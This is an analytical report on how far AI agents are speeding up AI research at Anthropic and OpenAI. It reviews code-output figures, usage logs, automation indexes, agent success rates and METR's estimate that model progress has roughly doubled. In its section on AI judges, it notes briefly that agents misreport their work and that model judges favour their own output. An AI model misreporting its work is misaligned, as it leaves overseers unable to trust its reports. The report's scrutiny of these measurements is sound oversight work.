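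Kwa concludes that code must be able to replace some of the other work. Kwa also considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because they would require researchers to code more than 23 times as fast as before while spending less than 17% of their time coding.

A reader of Kwa's analysis pointed out that someone who is confident that code can't replace much else could instead conclude from the 8-fold rise that people are writing more code than is good for their research. Another reader, who uses agents at work, gave the example of their own team, which can test product ideas more easily than before but comes up with good ones about as often as it used to.

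Kwa's equations can't settle this disagreement because they assume that researchers use their time well. It would help to know how Anthropic's researchers now divide their working day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. That might mean work is moving away from coding, but a company that has tripled in size in a year would probably have more meetings anyway.

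### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably helps more with a quick script for drawing a chart than with a change to the program that runs a large training job. Kwa therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds that can't easily replace each other, and assumes the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code.

If low-stakes and high-stakes code each took half of coding time before AI, researchers would have to write low-stakes code about 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code about 2.8 times as fast to produce 8 times as many lines overall. After adjusting how they divide their time, they would produce about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code. The average is 8, but the shortage of high-stakes code makes the extra low-stakes code less valuable, so the total value of the code rises to only about 6.2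 times its earlier level. The uplift is the square root of that, or 2.49.

The uplift is 2.33 if low-stakes code used to take 90% of coding time and 2.66 if it took 30%. Kwa considers shares outside that range implausible.

It would be lower still if AI greatly sped up the writing of a small amount of unimportant code and nothing else. Kwa thinks this is unlikely because people at labs now write very little code by hand, so AI must be helping with the important code too. This isn't conclusive, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial used AI often even though it slowed them down.

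### More lines for the same function

So far, the calculation has treated a line of AI-written code as equal to a line from before 2025. But AI may use more lines to do the same job, for example by adding long comments or handling errors that can't occur.

When a team writes more code after adopting AI, a count of lines alone can't show how many of the extra lines do something new. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) goes further, arguing that a team whose members write 40% more lines "has measured verbosity, not productivity". That is too strong, because some of the extra lines may do something new.

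Kwa estimates verbosity from METR's 2025 trial. Ten of the developers had completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. That is a wide range, and the AI tools were much older than the ones Anthropic's staff use now. Taking the central estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls "sketchy", the real increase in code is

8 / 1.83 = 4.4 times

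The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08. Using METR's original figure of 47% more lines instead leaves 5.4 times as much code and gives an uplift of 2.3.

Kwa doubts that verbosity can explain much more than half of the 8-fold rise, because most of the rise came after late 2025, when AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Output per person was then 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models aren't much wordier than those they replaced. If the whole increase up to late 2025 was padding and none of the later increase was, engineers would still be producing 3.2 times as much real code, for an uplift of 1.8.

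That reasoning fails if the same model writes longer code once people stop reading it. Kwa concedes this could happen, because researchers who produce code very quickly may not have time to read it.

One reader estimated that AI uses 25–66% more lines for the same function, or 50–100% more counting unnecessary tests and instruction files written for agents. They added that people may trim product code but are much less likely to trim research code. Someone who replied put the range at 1.25 to 2.5 times as many lines and suggested an inexpensive test in which a model deletes as many lines as possible from large samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. If much more of the AI code could be removed, that might rule out an uplift above 3.

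Anthropic also compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had submitted in the same month to the same part of the codebase. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, people deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than their own. This is reassuring about bugs but is weak evidence about verbosity, since nobody has to delete a program that works but is twice as long as it needs to be.

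### Code that is barely useful, or just fun to write

Extra code can also go toward new work that hardly matters. Kwa mentions examples from METR that nobody would have done by hand. Staff have built a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

Kwa argues that such code must have some value. Most people at METR write it less than 25 times as fast with AI as without. If someone chooses to spend an hour on 25 lines of it rather than one line of important code, each of those lines should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much. But this minimum is very low. If half of Anthropic's code were worth a tenth as much per line as the rest, the 8-fold increase would amount to only 4.4 times as much useful code, about the same as the figure corrected for verbosity.

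The argument also assumes that people choose sensibly, and they may simply enjoy working with agents. In a made-up example, a researcher used to code for half the day and now does so for three quarters of it. AI makes coding 5⅓ times as fast, so code output is 8 times what it was, but the researcher does only half as much of everything else. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives

uplift = (8 × 0.5)^0.5 = 2

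Keeping to half a day of coding would have produced less code but a larger uplift, about 2.3. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI improves, whereas verbosity should stay closer to a constant factor. One reader suspected that engineers also write more code because the amount gets so much attention inside and outside the company.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of the remainder might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. That is an uplift of about 1.6 by Kwa's simple formula.

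These estimates may be too low, because AI may also speed up the half of the job that isn't coding. If it makes that half even 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.83 rises to 3.22, and the 1.6 implied by Rush's figures rises to 1.8. To reach the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, with coding at half of working time, AI would have to double the speed of all the other work, and every new line of code would have to count in full.

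Each discount is a guess, but together they could easily bring the uplift below 2. An uplift close to 1 would be much harder to reconcile with the figures, because it would mean that real code output had barely grown.

### Whose code the figure counts

Anthropic describes the 8-fold increase as that of a typical engineer, but Kwa notes that it is a ratio of averages. A few people can raise an average a lot. Suppose half of the engineers merge 15 times as much code as before and the other half merge the same amount. The average increase is 8-fold, but Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 3.87 for the first group and 1 for the second. The average uplift is then 2.44, compared with 2.83 if every engineer's output had risen 8-fold.

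The average also depends on who is counted, and Anthropic's chart counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start writing small programs, they lower the average. If people who rarely contributed stop altogether, the average goes up without anyone writing more. Kwa doesn't think such changes matter much, but Rush is less sure.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, avoid part of this problem by following the same employees over time. According to the Korean summary, they compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. They found that people's output rose as they adopted AI tools, which changes in who works at Anthropic can't explain. But the engineers chose when to start using agents, and some may have started just as they took on a project that needed a lot of new code.

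The effect on research also depends on what the code is for. One reader thought most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code. That code brings in customers for Anthropic but does little for research. Kwa agrees that research would be speeding up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs.

### Epoch AI's study of the Codex repository

Estimating the work behind a piece of code avoids some of the problems with counting lines. Epoch AI made such estimates for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose code is public, focusing on 41 contributors whom OpenAI allows to change that code directly.

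Epoch AI asked three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would have needed to write each merged change without AI. It told them to judge difficulty rather than length, since renaming something across 500 lines can be quick while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, split it evenly across the days the contributor worked on the change, and totaled each person's hours per day.

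In the second quarter of 2025, 2.0% of these contributor-days produced work that would have taken 24 hours or more unassisted, which is more than anyone could do by hand in a day. A year later, 8.2% did. The first figure represents only about two of 101 contributor-days. The share was 0.7% and 1.0% in the next two quarters before rising to 5.1% in early 2026, when Anthropic's output per engineer was also rising fastest.

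Epoch AI describes its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently. For example, an engineer might use AI to write and merge a feature that would take 30 hours by hand. Without AI, that engineer might have settled for a simpler version that takes five hours. AI has then saved at most five hours, although the estimate is 30. METR describes the same gap between uplift on new tasks and uplift in value.

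The estimates are also rough. The three models ranked the changes by difficulty in mostly similar ways, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI adapted its method from METR (2026), which used an AI judge on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. METR estimated that these staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on tasks where they used Claude Code. Its judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but that judge had the whole transcript, while Epoch AI's judges had mainly the finished code.

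If all the estimates are twice as high as they should be, a day rated at 24 hours contains 12 hours of work, which an engineer could do by hand in one long day. The upward trend is more reliable, because a constant error would affect both years equally. Part of the increase could still be spurious if AI-written code looks like more work than it is, since the later changes presumably contain more of it.

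In the latest quarter, three quarters of contributor-days still came to less than 12 hours. An engineer who used to do four hours of coding a day and now does 8 times as much would average 32 hours' worth a day. The Codex contributors seem to be well below that on most days, although a few very productive days could raise their average considerably. Epoch AI also can't see what they write in OpenAI's private code, and they work at a different company from the engineers behind the 8-fold figure. Still, the contrast is some evidence that counting lines of code exaggerates how much more work engineers are getting done.

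## Usage logs and automation ratings from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI could judge the Codex contributors only by the code they merged. OpenAI and Anthropic can also see what their staff ask agents to do, how long the agents run and how often a person has to step in. Both companies published such figures in 2026.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly. These amounts are based on what outside customers would pay, not on OpenAI's own costs. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

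Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. By November, top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Such heavy use is some evidence that OpenAI finds agents valuable, because the chips that run them could be running experiments or serving customers. It is weaker evidence than bills paid to a supplier, for which a company would presumably expect at least as much value back. OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their use, and the company has other reasons to let them use a lot, such as testing its own product.

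Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher, although a growing number of people run four or more at once. Runtime doesn't measure how much agents accomplish, since an agent may do a day's work in ten minutes or spend all night on a bad idea, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI has gained three extra researchers for each one it employs.

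### More experiments and fewer questions

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose during 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot. A researcher with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI.

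Events in August suggest that chips were scarce. OpenAI found early signs that its new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and from 7 August it required staff to run Astra only in more secure systems. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. If so, agents that write code faster will partly add to the experiments waiting. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

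Researchers now ask each other for less help, which more chips can't explain so easily. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for people whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. These declines are useful evidence because they don't depend on an AI's judgement and they concern debugging, which takes up much of a research engineer's time, but they don't show how many hours anyone saved. Anthropic quotes an employee who regretted a similar change and called each favour now asked of Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

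### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so this share doesn't measure how much time the agents saved.

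OpenAI's updated figures from November show that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Despite this rapid improvement, agents still failed or needed help on most tasks in both groups.

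The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. If the rate covers only unassisted work, some of the other 75%, which Udinmwen describes as failures, are presumably tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system and work for every user, which may be why agents do worse at it than their results on isolated optimisation problems suggest.

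OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 60 of 100 tasks had clear outcomes and the agent succeeded at 42 of them, the reported success rate would be 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on the other 40. Outcomes are probably least clear in work such as interpreting an odd result, where no test can confirm the answer and agents have done badly in other studies. The published success rates may therefore be too high for research as a whole.

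### The "automated research intern"

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it says it has reached that goal. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI relied on its own metrics.

OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks, including some that would take a person a few days, but it doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much direction the system may need. An agent that finished one in five three-day tasks, with several corrections, would arguably qualify. By that standard the claim is plausible, since METR found that OpenAI's models could complete some tasks that take a person about a week.

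The claim is also modest, since OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. An intern who needs a well-defined task is less useful to a team that has trouble defining them. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Epoch AI's phases and levels

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their use of agents with the list of AI research tasks that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Economists have long used O*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each, to study automation. Its tasks are too broad for this purpose, since one of them is simply to solve problems "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list, with six phases:

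- **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design** research ideas and engineering plans.
- **Build** code and datasets.
- **Run** training and evaluations, and keep the hardware and the finished models working.
- **Analyse** experiments, models and other people's work.
- **Communicate** findings, feedback and decisions.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into these phases. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. That small share is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision to cancel a project fits in one sentence, while the code for an experiment may fill thousands of lines.

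Epoch AI also rates how far AI has automated each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. The examples in this table are made up, and are all about keeping a training run going overnight.

| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | People | An engineer watches the charts and restarts failed machines |
| 1, marginal | People, with occasional help | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
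| 2, assists | Mostly people, who review everything | AI summarises the logs, and the engineer finds and fixes the fault |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction | An agent diagnoses the crash and writes a fix, and the engineer decides what to try and restarts the run |
| 4, leads | AI does most of it from a general request | Asked to keep the run healthy, an agent finds the fault and prepares the restart, which the engineer approves |
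| 5, autonomous | AI, with little or no human involvement | The agent handles the whole night by itself |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". Levels 3 and 4 are especially hard to tell apart because the difference depends on how closely a person directs the work, and two engineers may supervise the same agent quite differently. Epoch AI also warns that the tasks involved in research may change. For example, AI systems might not need to write each other memos, so memo writing could stay at a low automation level without slowing research.

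### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each lab divides its computing power. Anthropic built the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's levels, to measure how much of the research AI performs.

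Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation rating.

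By August, AI led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

Anthropic's method covers far more kinds of work than a benchmark does, including work that a computer can't score. But the sample contains only recorded work. Work with agents leaves long logs, while two researchers who drop an idea over lunch may leave no record. A July sample also includes work that people took on only because AI had made it easy, so the share of work that AI leads can rise even if AI takes over none of the work people were already doing.

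A small improvement can also produce a large jump in the index. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in the spring because the agent needed one or two decisions from a person each time, a slightly better model that didn't need that help would move them all to level 4 at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore good evidence that agents need less direction than they did in February, but it doesn't mean that they contribute 26 times as much.

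### Why 26% led by AI does not mean 26% faster

The index rates who does the work, not how long the work takes. Suppose a team's work took 100 hours before AI: 26 hours on tasks that AI now leads, 64 on tasks where it collaborates and 10 on the rest. If AI halves the time people spend on the tasks it leads and saves a tenth of it on the collaborative ones, the total falls to

13 + 57.6 + 10 = 80.6 hours

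and the team is 1.24 times as fast. If AI saves nine tenths of the time on the tasks it leads and half on the collaborative ones, the total is

2.6 + 32 + 10 = 44.6 hours

which makes the team 2.24 times as fast. The ratings are identical in both cases. Most of the difference comes from the collaborative tasks, so the 26% figure isn't even the most important one for estimating the speed-up.

The example treats the percentages as shares of working time, but shares of task categories can be quite different. Epoch AI splits a task in two when AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. If a company lists ten kinds of routine scripting separately and "choose the next research direction" as one item, AI could lead ten of the eleven items while people still do the most valuable one. The result then depends largely on how much weight each item gets.

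Even if agents really save engineers hours, models may not improve faster. An agent that leads the monitoring of a training run lets an engineer sleep, but the run takes just as long unless the agent notices a failure sooner. The effect on R&D speed depends on whether engineers spend the time they save on work that was holding up the next model.

### Success rates in Claude Code

Anthropic has also published success rates for its staff's sessions with Claude Code. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. Anthropic sorts the tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. In open-ended tasks, the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% half a year earlier.

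In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little more than some text about the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

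Anthropic's 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic groups tasks by how vague they are, while OpenAI groups them by how long they would take a person, and a vague question can be quick to answer.

A success rate can rise for several reasons, and Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can move it in the short term. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 80% of its tasks are easy. Its overall rate is 78%. A better model succeeds at 92% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, but people trust it with more hard tasks, until half are hard and the overall rate falls to 63.5%. Reporting each difficulty separately removes much of this problem, but problems within the open-ended group may still become harder or easier.

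People may also correct an agent less because they check its work less. An engineer who used to read every line and now looks only at the final chart will miss some mistakes they once would have corrected, and the judge may count those sessions as successes. Less checking can't easily explain a 50-point rise, especially since engineers would notice if their training jobs kept crashing. It could explain some of the rise for exploratory work, where a wrong answer doesn't cause an obvious failure.

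### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make the small decisions that direct an investigation. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher took an unhelpful direction before correcting course. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

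The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic stresses that this comparison isn't fair, because it picked moments where the researcher could have done better. As a check, it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

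One can combine the two results in a rough calculation. If a share f of all decisions are like the first set and the rest are like the second, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion in a share

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

of all cases. If a quarter of researchers' decisions are detours, that is 31%. It reaches 50% only if more than two thirds are. Real decisions mostly fall between these two extremes, and a suggestion as good as the researcher's wouldn't necessarily count as better, so the calculation shouldn't be taken too literally. But it gives no reason to think that Mythos Preview would have directed these investigations better than the researchers did.

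A model that is often right when a person is wrong can still be valuable as a second opinion. But researchers don't know they are on a detour until later, and if they always followed the model's advice, they would often give up a good idea for a worse one.

The comparison between models is more informative than the comparison with people, since all the models faced the same moments. The improvement from 51% to 64% is about 17 of the 129 cases, which is probably more than luck, though the sample is small. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have, and it is easy to overrate a plausible idea that nobody has tried.

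### AI judges and the missing comparison

Nearly all these measurements depend on AI judges, and the companies have little alternative at this scale. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. It also reports that Anthropic's safety monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them.

More data won't correct any systematic errors an AI judge makes. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A Claude judge compares Claude with people in the next-step test and rates Claude's contribution in the index. Agents also misreport their work, so a judge that relies on an agent's account may accept a result that an expert would reject. A constant bias would affect trends less than absolute levels, but companies may change their judges as new models come out. Experts could estimate the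 size of the judge's errors by regrading a random sample of sessions. OpenAI acknowledges that success rates are "complex to develop and validate".

As with the shares of code, the companies choose what to publish. Fast progress impresses investors and also supports the call by Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. But both companies also published unflattering numbers. OpenAI reported the 25% for serving code, and Anthropic reported the 20% from its check, though only in a footnote.

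A bigger problem for estimating a speed-up is that the logs contain no comparable group of people working without agents. Nearly everyone at OpenAI now uses agents, and the few who don't probably have unusual jobs. The companies also gained chips, staff and experience between August and January, so comparing those months doesn't isolate the effect of agents.

An unplanned outage could provide a rough comparison, since it would take agents away from everyone, however useful they were for the task. But people would put off some work until the agents came back, so a day's outage would make agents look more valuable than they are.

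Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to data similar to what its internal risk teams have. The evaluators could check how Anthropic sampled and rated the work. METR has already made one outside assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

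## METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, rather than how much agents help with each part of the work, and then judged how much of the change in pace was due to AI. It concluded that the models are improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason. This is the most direct public estimate of R&D acceleration at a lab, but outsiders can't check much of it.

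### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that its staff also saw measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

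METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. But it had their benchmark scores and the date each became available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. Anyone who tracks only public releases can miss months of progress, during which the newest model may already be helping to build the next.

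Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

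Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a list of what slows training at one lab would help its rivals, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter to hand over the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

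Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

### One scale from many benchmarks

METR measured the pace of improvement with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes combine many benchmark scores into one number, because no single benchmark can separate the weaker models from the stronger ones in both 2024 and 2026. The 2026 models all get nearly full marks on easy benchmarks, and the 2024 models all fail hard ones.

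An index of this kind estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In simplified form,

score / (1 − score) = e^(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a new model is better by enough to triple the left-hand side. It would raise a score of 10% to 25%, a score of 50% to 75%, and a score of 90% to about 96%. The index counts all three as the same amount of progress.

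Small errors matter most on nearly saturated benchmarks. In this formula, raising a score from 96% to 97% takes about seven times as large a gain in capability as raising it from 50% to 51%, yet a few badly written questions could account for a one-point difference. METR warns that the benchmarks behind AECI are increasingly saturated.

To look for a change of pace, one can plot each model's AECI score against its date and fit a line that bends at a chosen moment. METR compares progress before and after October 2025. With time t in years, the simplest such line is

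AECI = starting level + b × t + c × (years since October 2025)

where the last term is zero for earlier models. Scores rise by b points a year before the bend and by b + c afterwards, so

acceleration = (b + c) / b

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have recently been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The recent line on its chart rises by 29 points a year, according to a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the earlier rate must have been about 15 points a year.

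### Why the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9

The 95% confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or possible errors in the index's assumptions.

One of those assumptions is how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Raising a model's benchmark score from 20% to 50% takes a large improvement if the questions range evenly from easy to very hard, but a small improvement could be enough if most of them are about equally hard. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on this assumption, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

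The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look comparatively weaker than they are.

Epoch AI's tests of models on tasks from its own work give some support to the second explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on those tasks, although the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. But the comparison covers two models at one point in time, and the dispute is about a trend.

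The rise could also be a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview was the first of a new family of models, ranked above Anthropic's Opus models. If progress had continued at 15 points a year and Mythos had added a one-time 14 points, the year's total would also have been 29. Later models could help distinguish the two explanations, because after a single jump they should improve at the old rate again.

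Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could still support the case for a single jump. The newer internal models make that much less plausible because they continued to improve quickly. In dprkay's redrawn version of METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic's progress did speed up lastingly, but to less than 1.9 times the earlier rate.

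Anthropic may also have been going through a slow period before late 2025, which would make a normal pace afterward look fast.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted as well as on AECI, so not all of AECI's weaknesses apply to it. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because agents do much worse when people judge the work.

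### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A bend in the line doesn't show what caused it, since a new technique can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI tested for such bends by fitting several curves to earlier results and comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence that progress on its index had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

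METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Hiring and new chips had contributed to the pace of improvement for years, so they can explain a faster pace only if they grew faster than before or suddenly became more useful. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI are redacted.

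The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. Brinsa reports that one researcher said some experiments hadn't been worth a day or two of coding before, but that AI now lets people test many more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The speed-up so far therefore comes mainly from AI helping people.

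Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out faster growth only in the compute used to train models, while labs also use compute to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas worth testing, the lab has a strong incentive to give them twice as many chips to test them. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

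Redwood Research's formula for the pace of better methods, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, shows how that can happen. If labour and experiment compute both double, better methods arrive twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would make them arrive 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, which is 46% of the increase from doubling both.

This depends on Anthropic having expanded its experiment compute as much as its researchers could use, and the argument from incentives doesn't establish that it did. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth having, AI is also indirectly responsible for their effect. But the distinction between AI's direct effect and its effect through extra chips matters to a government deciding what to regulate, and Tadepalli concludes that limits on R&D compute would work better than one would expect from METR's 80% figure.

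Tuning to benchmarks could also mislead METR. If Anthropic began around October 2025 to train its models on tasks more like those in AECI, their scores would have risen faster without an equal gain in usefulness. This could happen even without deliberate tuning, because companies have good commercial reasons to train on coding and other work that a computer can check. METR describes the connection between these scores and broader real-world ability as uncertain.

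Taking METR's figures at face value, AI's part of the acceleration is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, also puts the speed-up at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's review of public optimisation contests through August had found no clear acceleration.

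Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent the pace from rising further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them or how close any bottleneck is.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

METR's estimate of about two is especially significant because Anthropic has a threshold at that level in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026. As Cotra sets it out, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

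- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A lab can reach this threshold with people still in charge of every project. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing that possibility, because the report focused on whether AI could fully automate research.

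When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered itself well short of a doubling, estimating that this would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Its models' scores had already started to rise faster, but Anthropic argued that if AI was the cause, it was an earlier model, not Mythos Preview. Redwood Research thought this argument was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up progress noticeably, Mythos Preview should speed it up more.

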